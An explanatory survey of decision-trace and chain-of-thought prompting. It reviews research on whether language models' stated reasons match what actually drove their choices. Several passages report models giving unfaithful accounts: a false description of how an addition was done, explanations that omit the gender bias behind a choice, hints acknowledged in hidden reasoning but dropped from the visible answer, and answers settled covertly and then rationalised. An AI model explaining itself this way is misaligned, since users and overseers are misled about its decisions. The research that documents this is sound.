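# Decision-trace prompting: asking language models to explain their choices step by step

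## What is decision-trace prompting, and when is a trace faithful?

Decision-trace prompting means asking a language model to make a decision and explain how it reached it. A shopper might write, "Here are four breakfast cereals with their prices and sugar content. Pick one for me and explain how you picked it." Someone worried about a parent might write, "My father is 61, has had a tight pain in his chest for twenty minutes and is sweating. How urgently does he need care, and why?" Each reply will contain a decision and a decision trace, the text in which the model states how it reached the decision. Readers draw conclusions from the trace that the decision alone would not support. A shopper who reads that the model chose a cereal for its low sugar content expects it to pick low-sugar cereals next time. A son who reads that his father's sweating made the case urgent may relax when the sweating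 stops. Both inferences assume that the trace describes what produced the decision.

"Decision-trace prompting" is a descriptive label rather than the name of a research field. Most papers use the term "chain of thought" for the reasoning steps a model writes on the way to an answer. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) uses "self-explanations", and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses "natural language explanations". In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use "self-report" for any statement a model makes about its own nature, inner workings or behaviour. A self-report can therefore describe a habit that runs through hundreds of decisions.

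The practice in its present form dates from 2022. Before then, explanations usually came after the answer. One exception, described in the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), was the work of Nye and colleagues, who had models write out intermediate computations on "scratchpads". In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples into the prompt, each with a question, reasoning steps and an answer, and the model then answered a new question in the same way. With eight such examples, the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

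### Before the decision, after it, or in another conversation

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, using one forward pass for each. In a pass, the text so far enters at the bottom of a stack of layers, each layer transforms the numbers it receives (the model's activations), and the top layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the next pass on the longer text. Within a pass, information only moves up the stack. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through the written text, which therefore serves as the model's working memory.

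The position of the trace therefore matters. Call the prompt *x*, the decision *y* and the trace *z*. In a reason-first reply, the model draws *z* from P(*z* | *x*) and then *y* from P(*y* | *x*, *z*). The trace is part of the input to the decision, so a different trace can lead the model to choose a different cereal. But if the model would pick the oat flakes whatever the trace contained, P(*y* | *x*, *z*) barely varies with *z*, and the reasons have little effect on the decision even though they come first.

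In an answer-first reply, the model draws *y* from P(*y* | *x*) and only then draws *z* from P(*z* | *x*, *y*). The trace cannot have produced the decision, because the model wrote the decision first. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a typical prompt of this kind. The model first answers a question about an image, and a follow-up message then asks why it gave that answer and tells it to "only mention objects that were relevant for your decision". When Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning after the answer, the models did about as well as with no reasoning. However, if the request for reasons is already in the prompt when the model answers, it is part of *x*, and *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that it may influence the decision.

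An answer-first trace may still be true. While writing it, the model can use the activations computed for earlier tokens, and there is some evidence that models do so. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) forced the out-of-place word "bread" into a reply by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In the next turn, the model described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the activation pattern for "bread" at a point before the word, the model described the word as intended, so its description depended on more than the visible text. Lindsey adds that such abilities are highly unreliable and usually fail. Comșa and Shanahan argue that a model's description of the process behind its own creative writing is not a valid example of introspection.

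A separate report is given in a different conversation from the choice. If a user asks how much sugar counts when the model chooses cereals, the model can't consult an earlier choice or the activations behind it. It can draw only on the question and on the dispositions that training left in its parameters. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to choose products on behalf of fictitious characters, then asked about the characters' preferences in a fresh context so that no model could work out its preferences by rereading its answers.

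The literature has its own names for two of these arrangements, "explain-then-predict" for reason-first and "predict-then-explain" for answer-first.

Current reasoning models complicate the scheme because they produce a long stretch of reasoning before the visible reply. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models*, developers never see the raw reasoning tokens of models such as GPT-5.5, but they can request a summary. If the shopper asks for reasons first and the choice second, the hidden reasoning may already contain the choice, in which case the visible "reason-first" trace comes after the decision. The reasoning and the visible reply can also differ in content. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined twelve open-weight models and found that in 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a misleading hint, the thinking text mentioned the hint but the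 visible answer left it out.

Asking a follow-up question may not help. In OpenAI's multi-turn example, the system carries the visible messages forward and discards the reasoning tokens. A model then asked "why did you pick that one?" has to answer without the text in which it may have made the choice. Developers can pass the reasoning back in, and OpenAI recommends doing so when the model calls external tools, but the user usually can't tell whether they have.

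### Faithful, plausible, accurate, grounded

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace correctly describes what produced the decision. Some systems provide faithful traces by design. Lyu (2024), in *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models*, compares two scam detectors that both miss a message asking for gift cards. One follows a decision tree, so an engineer can trace its path and see that no branch checks for gift cards. The other is a neural network, which provides no such path. Asking a language model to write out its steps does not solve this problem because, as Lyu points out, token-by-token generation does not guarantee that the answer comes from the mechanism the explanation describes.

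Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness into four conditions. A step has causal relevance if replacing it with its negation would change the answer. Causal dependence means that the answer rests on the stated reasoning. In their example, a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm has a perimeter of 30 cm, but the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning where the number came from. A trace is complete if it discloses every critical cause, though it need not include every internal computation. It is sound if the reasoning is good. The paper calls the four conditions jointly necessary, but also grants that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. The second position is better, because a trace can correctly describe a bad inference.

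*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a rival working definition, in which an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

Plausibility is how convincing a trace is to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Accuracy is whether the decision itself is right, such as whether the sum is correct or the urgency level is the one the patient needs. Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy can each be present without the others. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Inside the model, researchers found features for ordinary addition alongside something like a lookup table, which handled "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". Asked how it got its answer, which was correct, the model gave a very plausible but false account, describing the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying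 the one.

A trace can be faithful even when the decision is bad. In the chest pain example, suppose a model tells the family to wait until morning, saying that the pain began after gardening and is probably a strained muscle. If the gardening really did lead to that answer, the trace is faithful, but the advice may be fatal. Medical studies call this kind of error under-triage, recommending less urgent care than the case needs. A faithful trace is useful here because it exposes the bad inference. A trace can also be faithful without being plausible. "I chose the oat flakes because they were first on your list" would persuade few shoppers, but it may be what happened.

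When a model chooses between products, researchers can quantify what a correct description of its choice must contain. Suppose a model scores each cereal by scaling every attribute from 0 to 1, multiplying it by a weight and adding up the results, U = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*. Researchers can't observe the weights, but they can estimate them with a regression on many choices. Each estimate, called an attribute weight, measures how much a feature like price or sugar content counts. The revealed driver of a single choice is the attribute that contributed most to it according to the fitted model. This need not be the attribute with the largest weight. For example, suppose low sugar has a weight of 2 and low price a weight of 1. If the chosen box beats its rival by 0.3 on sugar and 0.8 on price, it gains 0.6 points from sugar and 0.8 from price, so price drove the choice. A trace that names sugar would identify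 the attribute the model generally weights more heavily, but not the one that drove this choice.

Even a report that matches the weights may match by luck. A self-report is grounded if the process it describes causes it. Lindsey gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model". The statement is true, but the model makes it because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its own architecture. Similarly, a model might praise low-sugar cereal because plenty of writing about breakfast does, while its choices happen to agree. If further training made the model indifferent to sugar and the report stayed the same, the report was never grounded. A report that always doubles the true weight of sugar, but rises and falls with it, is grounded but wrong. Atkinson and colleagues reserve "introspection" for reports that both match the behaviour and arise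 from its cause.

### A window, or more output to check

Wei and colleagues described the chain of thought as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" that suggests how it might have reached an answer and where it went wrong, but they added that fully characterising the underlying computation remained an open question. The strongest support for this view is the working-memory argument that a model cannot solve a hard enough task without writing down intermediate results, so at least part of the real computation has to pass through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* makes this argument but also notes that other relevant reasoning may never appear in the text.

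Barez and colleagues take the opposing view that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability and needs separate verification. Part of their argument is that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, does many things at once. To solve 24 ÷ 3, it may in parallel recall a memorised fact, recognise the multiplication table for 8 and compute the division, and if one route fails another can take over. A written trace has to list steps in order and usually gives only one route. The paper's first version, from 2025, also described an "order-flip", in which a model covertly settles on an answer early and then fits the reasoning to it.

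They also had GPT-4o sort 1,000 papers about chain of thought by the strength of their claims. By its count, 21.7% assumed that the trace is a true account of the computation and built a method or a safety argument on that assumption. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did so.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that much of the evidence confuses an incomplete trace with an unfaithful one. Any short text about a vast parallel computation must leave things out, and traces that fail a test based on planted hints often pass other tests of faithfulness. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues do not ask for every computation, and their revised version classifies the 36 + 59 case as missing information. The remaining dispute is over which omissions count. For a decision trace, a reasonable answer is that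 an omission matters if the decision would have been different without the omitted factor. By that standard, a trace of the sum can leave out the lookup table with little harm to the reader, but a trace that leaves out that the model chose the oat flakes because they came first on the list fails to explain the choice.

The working-memory argument is weakest for the everyday decisions considered here. A model can probably choose among four cereals in a single forward pass, and Wei and colleagues found that written reasoning brought little or no gain on one-step arithmetic problems. If the model can decide without the text, the text may or may not record the decision, and reading it more closely will not show whether it does. People misreport their reasons too, but researchers can run experiments on a model that they cannot run on a person.

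In a perturbation test, the experimenter changes the prompt, for instance by moving the oat flakes to the end of the list, and checks whether the decision and trace change as the trace implies. Other methods examine the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from the activations, such as the coming choice, before the model has written it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. In steering, the experimenter tests this by adding a direction to the activations, such as one associated with low price, and checking whether the choice changes.

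## How does asking for a process change the decision and the explanation?

Some decision-trace prompts, such as "explain how you picked it", leave the form of the reasoning open. Others prescribe a procedure, usually one that professionals use for such decisions, such as listing the possible diagnoses and ruling them out. Some include a whole decision tree. A prescribed procedure may lead the model to a better decision and may produce a trace that a professional can easily check, but neither result would show that the model followed the procedure.

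### Prompts that imitate a doctor's reasoning

In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (2024), Savage, Nayak and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about 500 diagnosis questions from the US medical licensing exam, with the multiple-choice options removed. They wrote five reason-first prompts, each with an instruction and the same two example cases, worked through in the style of reasoning the model was to imitate.

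| Prompt | What the model was to imitate | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | Step-by-step deduction, with the steps left open | 46% | 76% |
| Intuitive | Linking symptoms, signs and test results to the diseases they go with | 48% | 77% |
| Analytic | Working out the physiology or biochemistry behind the illness | 40% | 78% |
| Differential diagnosis | Listing possible diagnoses, then narrowing the list | 38% | 78% |
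| Bayesian | Starting from a prior probability and updating it with each finding | 42% | 72% |

GPT-3.5 got 31% right with no request for reasoning and no worked cases, so all five prompts helped it. But it did significantly worse with the analytic and differential-diagnosis prompts than with ordinary chain of thought. For GPT-4, none of the differences was statistically significant. On about 300 harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-4 scored 34% with the differential-diagnosis prompt and 38% with ordinary chain of thought, a difference that could also be due to chance.

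GPT-4 could therefore write in every requested style, but its accuracy barely changed. Savage and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The case descriptions may not have allowed a higher score. GPT-4's reasoning may differ so much from a doctor's that a doctor's strategies don't help it. Or GPT-4 may have reached its diagnosis some other way and then explained it in the requested format.

A model can imitate the sample reasoning in the Bayesian prompt by writing a series of rising percentages, without doing any Bayesian inference. In one worked case, a woman becomes breathless after hip surgery and has petechiae, tiny spots of bleeding under the skin. The sample reasoning raises the probability of a fat embolism from 0.05% to 5% because of the petechiae, then to 10% and 60% for other reasons. By Bayes' theorem, the first increase requires petechiae to be about 105 times as common in patients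 with a fat embolism as in those without one, but the sample includes no such figure.

The traces still had some practical value. Two physicians read 100 of GPT-4's differential-diagnosis traces without seeing the questions or the correct answers. They found false logic in 65% of the traces that led to wrong answers and 18% of those that led to right answers, so an error in the trace is a good reason to distrust the diagnosis. However, this difference is weak evidence that the traces are faithful, because a model that settled on a wrong diagnosis first and argued for it afterwards would also tend to write false statements.

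### Prompts that imitate decisions under uncertainty

A person deciding whether to see a doctor about a sore chest usually has fewer of the relevant facts than an exam question supplies. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) based their prompts on naturalistic decision-making, a field of psychology that studies how experienced people decide under uncertainty. Researchers in the field have found that these people rarely compare all the options. According to the theory of recognition-primed decision-making, they match the situation to a familiar one, imagine carrying out the usual response and adjust it if it would fail. Data-frame theory describes how people make sense of an unfamiliar situation. They start with a provisional interpretation, called a frame, which directs their attention to certain facts, and they keep, revise or drop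 it as they learn more.

The default prompt defined three levels of urgency: emergency, nonemergency (see a doctor, for example within the next week) and self-care. It asked only for the answer. The recognition-primed prompt added questions such as "Does this situation match any typical cases you know?" and told the model to simulate the usual decision and modify it if it would not work. The data-frame prompt listed seven operations, including questioning the frame and comparing it with alternatives. Both of these prompts had the model write its analysis before the answer.

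The 45 cases came from people who had described their symptoms on an "ask the doctor" website. Two physicians agreed on the right level for each and classed 2 as emergencies, 30 as nonemergencies and 13 as self-care. Kopka and Feufel ran ten ChatGPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 Thinking, ten times on every case with every prompt, producing 13,500 answers. Average accuracy was 63.3% with the default prompt, 67.6% with the recognition-primed prompt and 66.7% with the data-frame prompt. In self-care cases, accuracy rose from 13.4% with the default prompt to 29.8% with the recognition-primed prompt and 24.6% with the data-frame prompt. In nonemergency cases, it stayed between 82% and 83%.

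The overall gain came entirely from the self-care cases. Across all prompts, 88% of the errors were over-triage, or recommending more urgent care than the case needed. The new prompts made most models less cautious. GPT-4.1 never recommended self-care correctly with the default prompt but did so in 43.8% of self-care trials with the recognition-primed prompt, while its accuracy in nonemergency cases fell from 90% to 83.3%. With the data-frame prompt, it under-triaged in 4 of its 20 emergency trials, though Kopka and Feufel warn against drawing any safety conclusion from two emergency cases. GPT-5.2, the newest model they tested, gained essentially nothing and almost never recommended self-care with any prompt.

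The study doesn't directly test whether the style of reasoning helped or whether any reasoning would have had the same effect. It has no condition with a plain "think step by step", and its default prompt demanded a bare answer, which can itself affect the decision (a forced one-letter answer is the extreme case). Kopka and Feufel point out that reasoning models, which already reason before they reply, improved too. By the paper's figures, though, the recognition-primed prompt added an average of only 2.7 percentage points for the five reasoning models, compared with 6.1 for the other five, which suggests that part of the gain came from having room to reason. The paper's regression, which compares odds, instead finds larger improvements for reasoning models.

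In a separate experiment, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave the same 45 cases to 22 ChatGPT models with no instructions on how to reason. They asked for each answer ten times and kept the least urgent one. This raised average accuracy by 4 points overall and by 14 points in self-care cases, nearly as much as the recognition-primed prompt did (4.3 and 16.4 points). The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different sets of models, but it shows that mechanically selecting less urgent advice can produce a gain of this size. The recognition-primed prompt's better scores are therefore no evidence that a model compared the patient with a remembered case.

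### When asking for reasons makes the decision worse

Step-by-step prompts often lower accuracy on medical text. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from health records, case reports and online consultations, asking once for the answer alone and once for step-by-step reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning, the average score fell for 82 of the models. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, and weaker models generally lost more. In the four models they examined more closely, the loss grew with the length of the trace. Harder items produce longer traces, but answer-only scores fell much less across the same items, so difficulty alone does not explain the pattern. Many of these tasks involve extracting or classifying information, which may gain less from written reasoning than weighing up a course of action does.

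The same prompt can also improve one decision and worsen another within a single patient's case. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, used prompts that combined worked examples, model-written reasoning and shuffled answer options. With one version, GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing diagnostic tests rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, but its accuracy at identifying the possible diagnoses fell from 71.1% to 56.0%. They suspect that the longer prompt drew attention away from the patient's details. Their design can't isolate the cause, and with only 36 cases in total, the individual figures are uncertain.

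Asking a model for reasons can change its choice even when there is no right answer. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models answer survey questions about affordable housing as if they were particular US residents. In 20.6% to 35.3% of matched comparisons, depending on the model, the answer a model gave after writing a brief explanation differed from the one it gave without explaining. Some of these differences are noise, because each run was sampled randomly, so identical prompts would also have produced some different answers.

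The kind of explanation requested can also affect the choice. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between gambles and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence justification or a short mathematical one. Asking for an explanation changed the choices of conversational models more than those of reasoning models. The models usually came closest to maximising their expected payoff with the one-sentence justification rather than the mathematical one. Asking a model to recommend a cereal "and explain why" may therefore change which cereal it recommends, and the model would then be explaining a choice it might not have made otherwise.

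### Does a better prompt produce a more faithful trace?

To find out whether prompts affect faithfulness, researchers need to measure it separately from accuracy. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, proposed a perturbation test called causal concept faithfulness. A concept is a piece of information in the question, such as a patient's age. An auxiliary model rewrites the question with a different value for the concept, and the researchers measure how far the distribution of answers *Y* shifts:

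CE = average of D(P(*Y* | changed question) ‖ P(*Y* | original question))

The average runs over the alternative values. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. Matton and colleagues then count how often the explanations cite the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between these citation rates and the causal effects. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and −1 if the explanations systematically cite the wrong concepts.

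In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 had to say whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. With the genders swapped and everything else unchanged, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Calculated from these frequencies, the effect of gender is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42. None of the explanations mentioned gender, so gender's citation rate was zero.

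In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare prompts. They tested GPT-4.1-mini and two sizes of Llama 3 on 20 questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotyping, and 20 from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. The standard prompt was reason-first, with zero, three or ten worked examples (few-shot examples). An answer-first prompt reversed the order. In a two-stage version, the model wrote an explanation without answering, then received a second prompt to give the answer that best fitted it. In a masked version, placeholders such as "[Location]" hid the key facts. The model named the facts it needed and answered with only those revealed.

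| Prompt | BBQ: GPT-4.1-mini | BBQ: Llama 70B | BBQ: Llama 8B | MedQA: GPT-4.1-mini | MedQA: Llama 70B | MedQA: Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no examples | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Standard, 3 examples | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Standard, 10 examples | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Answer-first | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
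| Two-stage | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Masked | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

Worked examples had no consistent effect. On BBQ, each model scored highest with a different number of them. When McMillan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini examples written by Llama 70B, and vice versa, faithfulness fell in three of the four comparisons and rose in the fourth. The choice of prompt seems to matter more. For the two larger models on BBQ, the two-stage prompt gave the lowest scores, even though the model received its explanation as input before answering. Putting the reasons first evidently doesn't guarantee that they include the right facts. A person's gender can influence an explanation that never mentions it, and the explanation can then influence the answer.

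Accuracy did not reliably predict faithfulness. On MedQA with no examples, GPT-4.1-mini answered 92% of the questions correctly and Llama 8B only 44%, yet Llama 8B had the higher faithfulness score. Instruction tuning appeared to help, as the tuned Llama models scored 0.22 and 0.29 for faithfulness, against 0.08 and 0.02 for the untuned versions. McMillan and colleagues caution that the untuned models gave erratic answers and rambling explanations, which may have lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

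All these differences are tentative because the 90% intervals extend roughly 0.3 either side of each score. They hardly support the paper's statement that few-shot examples "significantly impact" faithfulness. The measure is also flawed because a correlation ignores scale, as McMillan and colleagues acknowledge. If explanations cite three symptoms 80%, 90% and 100% of the time, and the symptoms' true effects are 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the score is a perfect 1, even though none of the symptoms had much influence on the answer.

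Other experiments disagree about how much a prompt can do. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) found that few-shot examples consistently gave more faithful explanations than the alternatives when models judged whether two database records describe the same thing. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) concludes that prompting cannot create faithfulness. In its test, DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the sentiment of 100 short texts and had to explain why each reasoning step was necessary. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but a measure of how much the answer depended on them barely changed, from 14.1% to 15.4%. A differently worded prompt raised that measure from 11.9% to 20.6%, while accuracy dropped from 95% to 76%. This second result makes the paper's conclusion too strong, but the first shows that a model can write more about the importance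 of its steps without relying on them much more.

Reasoning models may not follow the instruction in their hidden reasoning. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that many of them appear to follow instructions in the visible reply but often break them while reasoning. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) reports that open reasoning models comply in fewer than 25% of the traces on that benchmark. A model may therefore present its reply as a recognition-primed decision after reasoning in a different way.

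A prompt can also make an explanation look better while making it less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to classify a text, such as a film review, and then edit it as little as possible so that their own classification would flip. They then gave each model its edited text to check whether the classification changed. When a model first had to identify the key evidence behind its classification and then edit that evidence, its edits were smaller and fell more often on words that human annotators had marked as evidence, but they flipped the classification less often. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that these edits reflected the structure of the prompt more than the basis of the model's decision.

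## When a model picks a product, does it name the attribute that decided the choice?

Matton and colleagues test faithfulness by repeatedly rewriting a question to find out which facts affect the model's answer. When a model chooses between products described by the same few attributes, researchers can instead estimate the weight of each attribute from many recorded choices, then check whether the model names the one that influenced its choices most.

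### From many choices to one driver

Suppose a model chooses between many pairs of cereals that differ in price, sugar and protein. Researchers first code each attribute as a number, with higher always better for the shopper, for example −1, 0 and 1 for low, medium and high protein. For each pair, they subtract cereal B's value from cereal A's. The difference *d* is positive where A is better, negative where B is better and zero where they tie. The researchers then fit a logistic regression to all the choices:

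logit(*p*) = *b*₀ + Σ *bᵢdᵢ*

*p* is the probability that the model chooses A, and logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Fitting finds the values of *b* that make the recorded choices most probable. Each *bᵢ* is an attribute weight. The constant *b*₀ measures any preference for A when the cereals tie on every attribute, perhaps because A comes first on the page.

An attribute's contribution to a single choice is its weight times its difference, *bᵢdᵢ*. The revealed driver is the attribute with the largest contribution towards the chosen side. Here is an example with invented numbers and *b*₀ set to zero:

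| Attribute | Weight *b* | Difference *d* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | 1.2 | +1 | +1.2 |
| Low sugar | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Protein | 0.9 | +1 | +0.9 |

The contributions add up to 1.6, so the model chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.6) ≈ 0.83. If it chooses A, price is the revealed driver. A model that then answers "protein" is wrong, but protein's contribution is only 0.3 smaller than price's.

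The choice may not depend on the attribute that contributes most to it. If the two cereals cost the same, the sum would fall to 0.4 and the model would still choose A with probability 0.60. If they had equal protein, the probability would be 0.67. B becomes the more likely choice only when both advantages disappear. The best short explanation would therefore name both price and protein, but a prompt for the single most important attribute rules out that answer.

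### Predictable choices, less reliable reasons

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) applied this method to choices between drugs, public policies and software. Each option had four attributes, each at a low, medium or high level. The drugs differed in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the software in capability, ease of adoption, reliability and maintainability. The prompt gave the model a goal, such as the best five-year outcome for patients. Each option beat the other on at least one attribute, so every problem involved a trade-off. Freedman and Toni presented each problem in four versions, using two attribute orders and swapping the labels A and B within each, to keep the layout from favouring an option.

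Freedman and Toni tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in a thinking and a non-thinking setting. The model had to give only a letter and then the most important attribute for that choice, which is an answer-first trace reduced to a word or two. For each theme and each of the eight model settings, Freedman and Toni fitted a regression to the choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 new ones.

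The regressions correctly predicted 80.4% of the choices on the new problems. Giving every attribute equal weight predicted 69.2%, and counting which option won on more attributes predicted 63.4%, so the models consistently weighed some attributes more than others. However, the attribute a model named matched the revealed driver in only 61.0% of cases. The match rate was 69.7% for policies, 57.4% for drugs and 55.9% for software.

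The models did not name attributes at random. In two control versions of the drug problems, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with packaging symmetry or label border thickness. The models named these irrelevant attributes in 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, and the regressions identified them as the driver in 1.1% to 1.6%. This is a weak test of self-knowledge, though, because the attributes are obviously irrelevant and a model that just named plausible ones would also pass.

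A second way of asking gave almost the same result. In a fresh context, Freedman and Toni showed the same models the two options and asked them to score how decisive each difference was from 0 to 1, without asking for a choice. Excluding ties, the highest-scoring attribute matched the revealed driver in 61.3% of cases. Models that had just made a choice were therefore no better at identifying its driver than models that had only been shown the options. This would be expected if models name an attribute by judging the options afresh, but the two prompts differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it.

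### How bad is 61%?

Even a perfectly truthful model could not have scored 100%, because the headline figure uses the driver of the choice that the regression predicts, which is not always the choice the model made. In the cereal example, the model would choose B about one time in six. Low sugar is the only attribute in B's favour, so a truthful model would then answer "low sugar", but the correct answer under the scoring rule would still be "price". Since the regressions mispredict about a fifth of the choices, the highest realistic score is about 80%. Among the choices they predicted correctly, the named attribute matched the driver about three times in four (61.0/80.4 ≈ 0.76).

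A model that named, at random, any attribute on which its chosen option is better could also score quite well. If the attribute levels are drawn evenly at random, the option with more advantages has one advantage in 24% of problems, two in 60% and three in 16%. Where the regression predicts the choice correctly, a random pick would therefore match the driver about 59% of the time (0.24 + 0.60/2 + 0.16/3), and more often if the model sometimes prefers the option with fewer advantages. Three in four is better than this, but not by a wide margin. In the software problems, GPT-5-nano without thinking matched the driver in only 36.8% of all cases, or 43% of the correctly predicted ones. This is worse than random naming, which suggests that the model kept naming attributes that counted for less in its choices.

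Many of the errors occur when two attributes contribute almost equally to the choice. When Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the choice the model actually made, the named attribute was wrong in 42.0% of cases in the quarter where the top two contributions were closest, but in only 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. A model that names protein when price contributed 0.3 more still gives the shopper useful information. The 11% are more worrying, because the regression finds one clear driver in those cases and the model still names another attribute.

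The regression is an approximation that assumes a difference of two levels counts exactly twice as much as a difference of one, and that each attribute contributes independently of the others. Freedman and Toni tested one alternative that relaxed the first assumption and another that relaxed both. The named attribute matched the driver in 60.9% and 60.5% of cases, compared with 61.0% originally, but the alternatives picked a different driver from the original in about 4% and 7% of cases. The overall gap therefore doesn't depend on one formula, though some mismatches counted as the model's errors may be errors in the regression. None of the versions can identify an influence outside the list of attributes. If a model chose a drug because it came first, the constant *b*₀ would absorb the effect, and no permitted answer could have reported it.

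The occlusion test avoids much of this problem because it removes an attribute and checks whether the choice changes. In three of the non-thinking settings, Freedman and Toni found 314 cases where the attribute the model had named differed from the revealed driver, and they removed each in turn. Removing the revealed driver changed the choice in 59.2% of the cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. When they instead set the attribute to "medium" for both options, the figures were 59.6% and 30.6%. Some of these changes are noise, since two answers to the same problem in the main experiment agreed only 73% of the time across reorderings and repeated samples. But noise should affect both figures alike, so the difference between them is good evidence that the regression often identified the more influential attribute when the model did not.

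Thinking helped three of the four models. The table shows how often the attribute a model named matched the revealed driver, first without thinking and then with it.

| Model | Drugs | Policies | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 66.5% → 72.2% | 80.4% → 85.2% | 61.7% → 77.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 51.1% → 60.3% | 55.4% → 75.0% | 36.8% → 55.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.2% → 63.3% | 70.3% → 78.9% | 59.4% → 64.7% |
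| Ministral-3-14B | 52.8% → 42.0% | 66.3% → 45.8% | 49.7% → 42.9% |

"Thinking" meant different things for different models. For the GPT models, it meant low instead of minimal reasoning effort. For Ministral, it meant a separately trained version of the model, so the decline may have little to do with thinking. That version's choices were also harder to predict, which lowered the highest score it could reach. The gains elsewhere may have come from models writing down the deciding attribute as they reasoned, before choosing, and then repeating it. Freedman and Toni scored only the final line, so their results can't confirm this.

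They interpret the overall pattern through the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that having a belief depends on stable patterns of behaviour and not on what a system is made of. On this view, the models have a weak, "superficial" kind of belief about which attributes matter, because they act on fairly consistent priorities. They can state those priorities only some of the time.

The pattern also held when Freedman and Toni had two of the models choose between cybersecurity plans for a hospital, each described by six attributes. The regressions predicted 84.7% and 89.0% of the choices, and the named attribute matched the driver in 64.4% and 56.0% of cases. However, all of these problems were synthetic and presented the attributes in a table, whereas a shopper's real options come with descriptions, photos and slogans.

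### A general principle and a particular choice

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. Freedman and Toni compared the two within a single decision. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) instead compared the general principles a model endorses with its choices in specific situations. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash questions such as whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations, then had them choose "she" or "he" for a nurse or an engineer. For each principle, they measured the difference between how often the model endorsed it in general and how often its choices followed it, from 0 (perfect consistency) to 1 (complete reversal). The difference averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini.

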